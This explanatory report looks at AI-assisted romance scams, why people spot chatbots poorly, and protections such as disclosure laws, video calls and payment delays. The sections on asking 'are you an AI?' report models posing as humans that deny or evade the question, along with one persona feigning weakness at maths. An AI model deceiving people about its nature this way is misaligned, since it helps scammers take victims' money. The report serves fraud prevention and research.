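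Advice could also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling AIs from humans. Yan and colleagues' participants had a d′ of about 0.12. If a warning made people with the same d′ suspect half of all humans, they would suspect about 55% of AIs. Of the 1,000 strangers, they would suspect 55 AIs and 450 humans, so AIs would still make up 11% of the suspects. They would catch 23 more AIs than before but also suspect about 200 more humans.

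It is uncertain whether real advice does better than this. Neither Yan and colleagues nor the San Diego researchers tested the official advice by giving it to only some participants. Yan and colleagues note that an explicit warning might change how people judge their partners. A hint did help people who read conversations between patients and clinicians, but these readers weren't chatting with anyone themselves.

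General suspicion may also protect people by leading scammers to give up on them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that insiders said they dropped targets with persistent doubts because building trust takes a lot of work. Scammers may drop a target who keeps raising doubts for poor reasons just as quickly as one who has good reasons. This protection could weaken as AI reduces the work of continuing with difficult targets.

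### Spotting an AI is different from spotting a fraud

Even knowing for certain whether you are chatting with an AI would not settle the more important question of whether you are being scammed. Many scammers are human. Honest people use AI to translate their messages or improve their writing, and companies openly run chatbots for customer service. The FBI acknowledged in a 2024 warning that creating or distributing synthetic content "is not inherently illegal".

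Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 strangers are scammers, of whom 40 use AIs to chat and 60 write their own messages. Another 60 strangers are harmless AIs. A perfect AI detector would flag all 100 AIs, but 60 of those would be harmless, and it would miss the 60 scammers who write their own messages.

Reported losses also suggest that looking for AI would miss a lot of fraud. According to FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, people reported losing $893 million to AI-enabled scams, out of nearly $21 billion lost to cyber-enabled crime, or about 4%. The true share is probably higher, since victims who don't realise AI was involved can't report it, and the total includes crimes that don't depend on conversation. But even if the share were five times as high, most of the money would have gone to crimes without AI.

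In romance-baiting scams, the partner is also likely to be human at the most dangerous point, when a senior worker takes over to get the money. A target who becomes cautious then and tests the partner may correctly conclude that the partner is human, and then send the scammer the money.

Before the scammer asks for money, the conversation may contain very little that looks like fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested software that flags harmful messages on 250 generated romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week and stopping before any request for money. It also tested the software on invented tax and online shopping scams. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of the tax scams and 76% of the shopping scams, but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those because of innocent messages. Such filters look at individual messages and may miss patterns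 that a careful person would notice over a week. Still, the result fits the nature of the scam, since honest friends also ask about each other's day and remember details such as a dog's name when they are getting to know each other.

Scammers can avoid scripted replies, evasion and bad grammar more easily than they can avoid making requests, because they eventually have to get money or something else of value from the target. The request may be indirect. Surrey Police warn that some fraudsters describe a crisis and wait for the target to offer help. Other behavioural signs are easier to fake. Insiders described using brief video calls with a swapped face to satisfy targets who wanted to see their partner, so the absence of video calls is stronger evidence of a scam than a video call is evidence against one.

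### Wrong suspicions and false reassurance

Yan and colleagues' participants were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly or wrote less casually, and some pupils at the summer camp voted out other children because their spelling and grammar were correct. In the group chats, "disagree" was among the typical words in explanations for verdicts that were wrong or that named someone as an AI, so people who argued may have attracted suspicion too.

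These habits suggest that formal, blunt or quick writers face more suspicion than others. Under Neighbourhood Watch's advice, people who write in a second language could look like foreign scammers because of their mistakes, and if they use AI to correct the mistakes, their English may look too perfect. The size of this problem is unclear. Yan and colleagues compared judges by age, education and region, which doesn't show whether particular groups were more likely to be wrongly suspected.

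A wrong suspicion does little harm if it only makes someone wait before sending money, but it does more if a lonely person breaks off a real friendship or an honest person has to keep proving that they are human.

False reassurance is probably the greater danger for someone with savings to lose. A target who has learned to look for scripted, evasive or unnatural replies may take a lively, specific conversation as a sign that the stranger is safe. That conclusion depends on two unsafe inferences, that a natural writer is human and that a human is honest. In the table's first row, a lack of suspicion lowers the chance that a stranger is an AI from 10% to 6%. With the casual GPT-4o, it doesn't lower the chance at all. A lack of suspicion is even weaker evidence about whether the stranger is a criminal.

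Raising the doubt directly can make this worse. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute suggests that a genuine romantic contact should understand any doubts. CIAC's British notice *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million in a year* tells people to mention that they are fraud aware and to treat a bad reaction as a key warning sign. A bad reaction is a good reason to stop, but a pleasant one proves little, since a real scammer and an AI partner in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* both responded pleasantly to doubts.

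### Whether real money would make people more careful

These experiments may underestimate how well people spot scammers, because the judges in most of them had nothing to lose. People might read more carefully when their savings are at risk, and almost no laboratory judge was asked for money by a stranger, which is itself a clue. Even the week-long experiment asked participants only to install a harmless app.

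The objection is right about fraud. The experiments probably understate how many people would refuse to pay, because they leave out the most useful warning. But the objection is a much weaker defence of the advice about writing style. During the weeks when a scammer is building trust, the target doesn't know that money is at stake, and so has less reason to examine the replies than a judge whose task is to find an AI. By the time the scammer asks for money, the target may also want the relationship to be real.

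Survey answers suggest that many people would overlook even strong behavioural signs. In February 2023, a survey of 2,000 people for Barclays found that 53% would be willing to overlook an online partner not wanting to meet in person, and 27% a refusal to video call. The same share, 27%, said they would send money to someone they were dating online to help with essentials such as food and bills. The questions were hypothetical, and people may be more or less cautious in practice.

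Lloyds Bank describes a customer it calls Mary, who met "Paul" through a Facebook group about a film. They messaged daily and spoke on the phone, but he never wanted to video call. When he said his bank account was blocked, she sent gift cards and money, and later she paid what he said was his daughter's hospital bill. She became nervous only when she couldn't afford any more and he suggested that she take out a loan. She told her own daughter, who made her realise it was a scam, but by then she had lost over £14,500. The bank doesn't say whether AI wrote any of Paul's messages. Even if Mary had known, she couldn't have worked out from that whether his daughter was ill.

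## Questions a target can ask, and protections that do not depend on the answer

Besides reading the replies closely, a target who doubts a stranger can ask outright whether the stranger is an AI, set a task that machines find hard, or ask for a video call. They can also follow rules that apply whether the stranger is a person or an AI, such as never investing through someone they have only met online.

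### Asking "are you an AI?"

Whether an AI admits to being one when asked depends mostly on its instructions. In 2025, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three commercial models that had been told to keep up a human persona, and none ever admitted to being an AI when asked.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six text chat models directly whether they were AI. Most nearly always said they were when their instructions described a helpful assistant. Giving them a simple character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% for most models. When the instructions also told them to hide being an AI, all six admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a rule that they must always disclose it when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

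*RealityTest* (2026), also from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 17 text models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected questions from people in five languages and put the direct ones to models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models' instructions didn't mention disclosing that they were AI. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, the highest being Claude Haiku 4.5's, with GPT-5.1 at 86% and GPT-4o at 13%. Models admitted to being AI less often in scam-like roles than in customer service.

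The researchers then added a sentence telling the best-performing models never to say they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90% of the time with no assigned role, but below 5% with the added sentence. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbid it to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. The researchers counted both evasive answers and outright denials as failures, so the 5% figure doesn't show how often Claude broke that rule. But an evasive answer is not much more help to a target than a denial.

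A professional role can also make a model less likely to disclose that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models with no assigned profession mentioned being AI in over 99% of answers to questions about their expertise. Models posing as financial advisers did so in 60% of answers, and those posing as neurosurgeons in 24%, though nobody had told them to hide it. An AI posing as an investment mentor might therefore fail to mention that it is an AI, even without instructions to lie.

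An admission is close to conclusive evidence that a stranger is an AI, since few people would claim to be one except as a joke. A denial is much weaker evidence. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 strangers are AIs, and that all the humans truthfully deny being one. If the AIs admitted it 92% of the time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did without the extra sentence, only eight of the 908 strangers who denied it would be AIs, or under 1%. If they admitted it 5% of the time, 95 of the 995 who denied it would be AIs, so a denial would lower the chance that a stranger is an AI only from 10% to 9.5%. The second case is the realistic one, because a scammer can add the extra sentence.

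The question also fails to expose a human scammer, who can truthfully answer "no, I'm a real person" even when pasting in replies from ChatGPT.

Many people wouldn't ask at all. In *RealityTest*, 784 people read descriptions of conversations and wrote what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of their replies contained a direct question about this, and such questions were rarer in the dating, social media and financial scam scenarios. The researchers think people avoid the question in dating because it could offend a real match. These participants were told to find out, whereas a target must first think of the possibility. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure on request can't help people who never ask.

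They still want developers to train models to answer truthfully whatever their instructions, so that scammers would have to do extra work to suppress the answer. They considered a universal "safe word" that would make any AI identify itself, but rejected it partly because attackers would know which phrase to train a model to ignore.

### Tasks that people find easier than machines

Websites have long used puzzles called CAPTCHAs, such as reading distorted letters, to keep out automated visitors. In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to chat by looking for single questions that people answer easily and language models get wrong, or the reverse.

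Counting letters is the best-known example. Software cuts text into chunks, many of them whole words, before a language model processes it, so the model has no direct record of the letters inside each chunk. Ten people and several models tried this and other tasks, and the people had 10 to 30 seconds for each question.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | GPT-4, writing code |
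|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter in a string of 30 | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Spell a word after swapping some letters | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Count the islands on a small grid map | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Pick out pictures made of typed characters | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers, to within 10% | 2% | 99% | 99% | Not tested |

The last column shows why such tests can stop working. The same model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 21% to 100% when the researchers told it to write a program. In 2023 a person had to suggest this, but many chatbots can now write and run code without being told to. Wang and colleagues expected this and warned that their method might stop working. The multiplication question has a different weakness, because a model can pretend not to know the answer, as the San Diego persona did when it claimed to be bad at maths.

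Developers can also train models on a test once it becomes famous. Asking chatbots to count the Rs in "strawberry" was a popular way to show their mistakes. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models answered correctly by November 2025, but that small changes, such as adding an extra R to the word, could still cause errors. The paper also presents signs that companies had trained recent models on this exact question. A target who finds a test in a news article should therefore assume that developers know about it too.

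Text drawn in typed characters, known as ASCII art, has held up better. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, generated 500 samples, each hiding a string of 7 to 15 letters and digits. None of the models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read any of them correctly. Chong is unsure how long this will last, and several companies have since released stronger models. He made the samples with a public library of fonts, so a programmer could probably write software to match the shapes. Such drawings also suit a website better than a phone, where a chat app may break the lines so that people can't read the text either.

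AI has also learned to pass many of the puzzles that websites use to block bots. According to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), designers moved from distorted text to logic games when AI learned to read the text, and models now pass some of the logic games over 90% of the time. *HLL* (2026) tested models on ten types of puzzle that require clicking and dragging. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed most of them but still made errors on tasks such as selecting icons in the right order.

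*Love, Lies, and Language Models* nonetheless suggests giving people counting or spatial tasks to try on a suspicious partner, but the study did not test this on its own participants. The best support for the idea from live chat comes from Jones and Bergen, whose judges were most often right when they said something strange or tried a known chatbot trick, though few did.

Puzzles are harder to use in a scam conversation than in a laboratory test. A worker supervising the AI can answer the puzzle. The AI can also refuse and ask why the target is being so weird, as an honest person might. The target also needs some nerve to set a friend or a date a puzzle mid-conversation. If the partner gives a badly wrong answer, or suddenly produces a recipe after being told to ignore its instructions, the target has good reason to stop. A correct answer or an irritated refusal is little evidence either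 way.

### What a video call still shows

People dating online seem to find it easier to ask for a call than to ask whether their partner is an AI. In the dating scenarios in *RealityTest*, people less often asked this question and more often asked for something that would reveal the answer, such as a video call.

Scam operations have prepared for this with brief face-swapped calls. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, at least three quarters of the 34 insiders interviewed about AI described using synthetic faces or voices. Face-swapping software replaces the worker's face with the one in the profile photos while the worker talks. Some operations instead use a real person who resembles the photos well enough for a short call.

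With either method, the call shows that a live person is probably involved, which is roughly what the target wanted to know. It doesn't show who the caller is, what the caller wants, or who wrote last week's messages. The software has more chances to fail if the call is longer and the caller has to move around and respond to unexpected requests. A stand-in would still pass that test, because the face is real.

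Refusing a call is still the stronger sign, but it only helps if the target asks early and doesn't accept a long series of excuses. After a successful call, the target should treat a request for money the same way they would have before it.

### Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) explains that the rule doesn't apply where the use of AI would already be obvious to a reasonably observant and well-informed person. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but not this one. Fines for breaking it can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

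The law also covers firms based outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office handles enforcement for chatbots from companies that also make the underlying model and for those built into the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most of the rest.

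The United States has no equivalent federal law, but several states have their own. California's BOT Act took effect in July 2019. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A 2024 Utah law requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a customer asks. Maine followed in 2025 with a rule for chatbots in commerce that a reasonable customer could mistake for a person. New York and California also have rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

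Reducing fraud is one of the EU rule's stated aims, according to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026), but those who comply will mostly be people who weren't planning a fraud. A legitimate company has a lot to lose from a fine, while a missing chatbot label adds little to the legal risk of a scam compound in Myanmar that is already committing fraud, often with trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators.

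The most common use of AI in scams may also fall outside the chatbot duty. When a worker asks ChatGPT for a reply and pastes it into WhatsApp, only the worker deals directly with the chatbot, and the worker already knows it is an AI. The target sees only a message from the worker's account.

A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a way that software can detect. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This could in principle help with pasted messages, but only as far as the technology allows, and chat messages contain little text to mark. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which light rewording by another program defeated such marks. A scammer can also run a freely available model that adds no mark.

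Disclosure laws may still help targets indirectly, by pushing companies to build models that are harder to make pose as humans. They could also do some harm, because if every legitimate chatbot identifies itself as an AI, people may start to assume that a chat partner who doesn't is human.

### Checking identity through another channel

The simplest protection against someone impersonating a friend, a relative or a bank is to contact the real person or bank in a way the target already knows. A parent who gets an urgent request for help from their child's "new number" can call the old one. A customer can ring the number printed on their bank card. This check works equally well against a human and an AI because it doesn't rely on anything in the conversation. The case for it rests mostly on the reasoning that an impostor on one channel usually doesn't control the other.

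The check requires the target to interrupt a conversation designed to feel urgent and to find the contact details independently. Calling a number the suspicious person supplied defeats the purpose. The check can also fail if a criminal has taken over the real person's account and the target uses that account to confirm.

Romance-baiting scammers usually pose as someone the target has never heard of, so the target doesn't already have a number to call. But the target can look up the stranger's supposed employer, call the switchboard and ask for that person. If the employee who answers knows nothing about the conversation, the stranger is using a stolen identity. If no such employee exists, the job is probably invented. A scammer can avoid this check by claiming to be self-employed, as the male character in the seven-day experiment was.

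An established social media profile is not a substitute for these protections. Workers interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described registering accounts with purchased identities. Setting up a profile with identity documents often cost only $70 to $100.

### Refusing to send or invest money

A target can also decide in advance never to send money to someone they haven't met in person, or invest on that person's advice. They don't have to detect anything to follow this rule, and it covers the step every romance-baiting scam depends on, which is getting the target to send money or invest. The target might occasionally refuse a loan to an honest online friend or miss a good investment tip, but that is a small loss compared with their savings.

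The rule is most useful against evidence that would otherwise seem convincing. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, scammers show targets early profits on a fake investment platform and often let them withdraw some real money, so a successful small trial investment doesn't show that the platform is genuine. When targets try to withdraw larger amounts, the scammers block them with invented fees, frozen accounts or "system errors". A professional-looking platform also proves little. One trafficking survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

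The rule tends to fail because the target stops thinking it applies. After weeks of daily messages, "someone I've never met" may no longer feel like a fair description of a close friend. The scammer may also never ask the target to send them money. The target opens an account in their own name, sees the balance grow and feels they are managing their own money. The rule therefore has to cover investment advice, recommended apps and offers to help manage someone else's account, as well as direct requests for money.

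The rule also has to hold once the target likes the other party, and the AI in the seven-day experiment was good at getting people to like it. People will probably find the rule easier to keep if they make it before meeting anyone online and tell a relative about it than if they weigh up each request from someone they like.

### Payment delays and bank checks

Delaying a payment counters the scammer's use of urgency. In the last stage of a romance-baiting scam, the scammer presses for larger investments and warns that the opportunity will soon disappear. If the bank holds the payment for a day or two, the target has time to calm down or ask someone else, and the bank has time to check the recipient. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

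This protection requires less of the target than any other, because the bank can apply it even when the target suspects nothing. The target mainly has to answer the bank's questions honestly, but scammers can coach them to lie, for example to say that the payment is for home improvements or that nobody is advising them. A target who trusts the scammer more than the bank may see the delay as an obstacle.

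Bank checks also cover only part of the money's path to the scammer. The first payments may be too small to attract attention. If a target transfers money to an account in their own name at a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange, the name check that many banks run will find nothing wrong. The fraud happens when the target then sends the cryptocurrency to the fake platform. By then the bank can no longer stop it, and cryptocurrency transfers are very hard to reverse.

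### Detection across a whole conversation

Software could warn people who never think to check, but existing message filters are poorly suited to the job. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three moderation tools, including Llama Guard 3, which missed the week-long romance-baiting conversations. The table shows how often each tool flagged at least one message in a conversation.

| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
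|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

All the flags that the three tools raised on romance-baiting conversations were mistakes. OpenAI's tool seems to do best only if these mistaken flags are counted. For example, it classed one friendly remark about rooting for someone's awkwardness as harassment.

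The OpenAI and Google tools also missed every tax and shopping scam, but they look for abusive language, so the comparison is a little unfair. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it has categories that cover crime.

The researchers propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for a pattern, such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. This makes sense because the pattern distinguishes the scam from a friendship, but they did not build or test the software. It would also have little evidence of a scam until the conversation turned to money, by which time the target may already trust the scammer.

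The software would also need access to the messages. Scammers encourage promising targets to move to encrypted apps, where the company that runs the app can't read the conversation. So the software would have to run on the target's phone, or the target would have to already be suspicious and willing to submit their private messages.

False alarms would also be a problem because most conversations are honest. If one in 1,000 conversations is a scam, a detector that catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would flag nine scams and about 100 honest conversations out of every 10,000. About 92% of its warnings would be wrong, and people would soon learn to ignore them. A detector that checked conversations only when someone was about to pay a new recipient would check far fewer honest ones, and it would warn the target before the money was sent.
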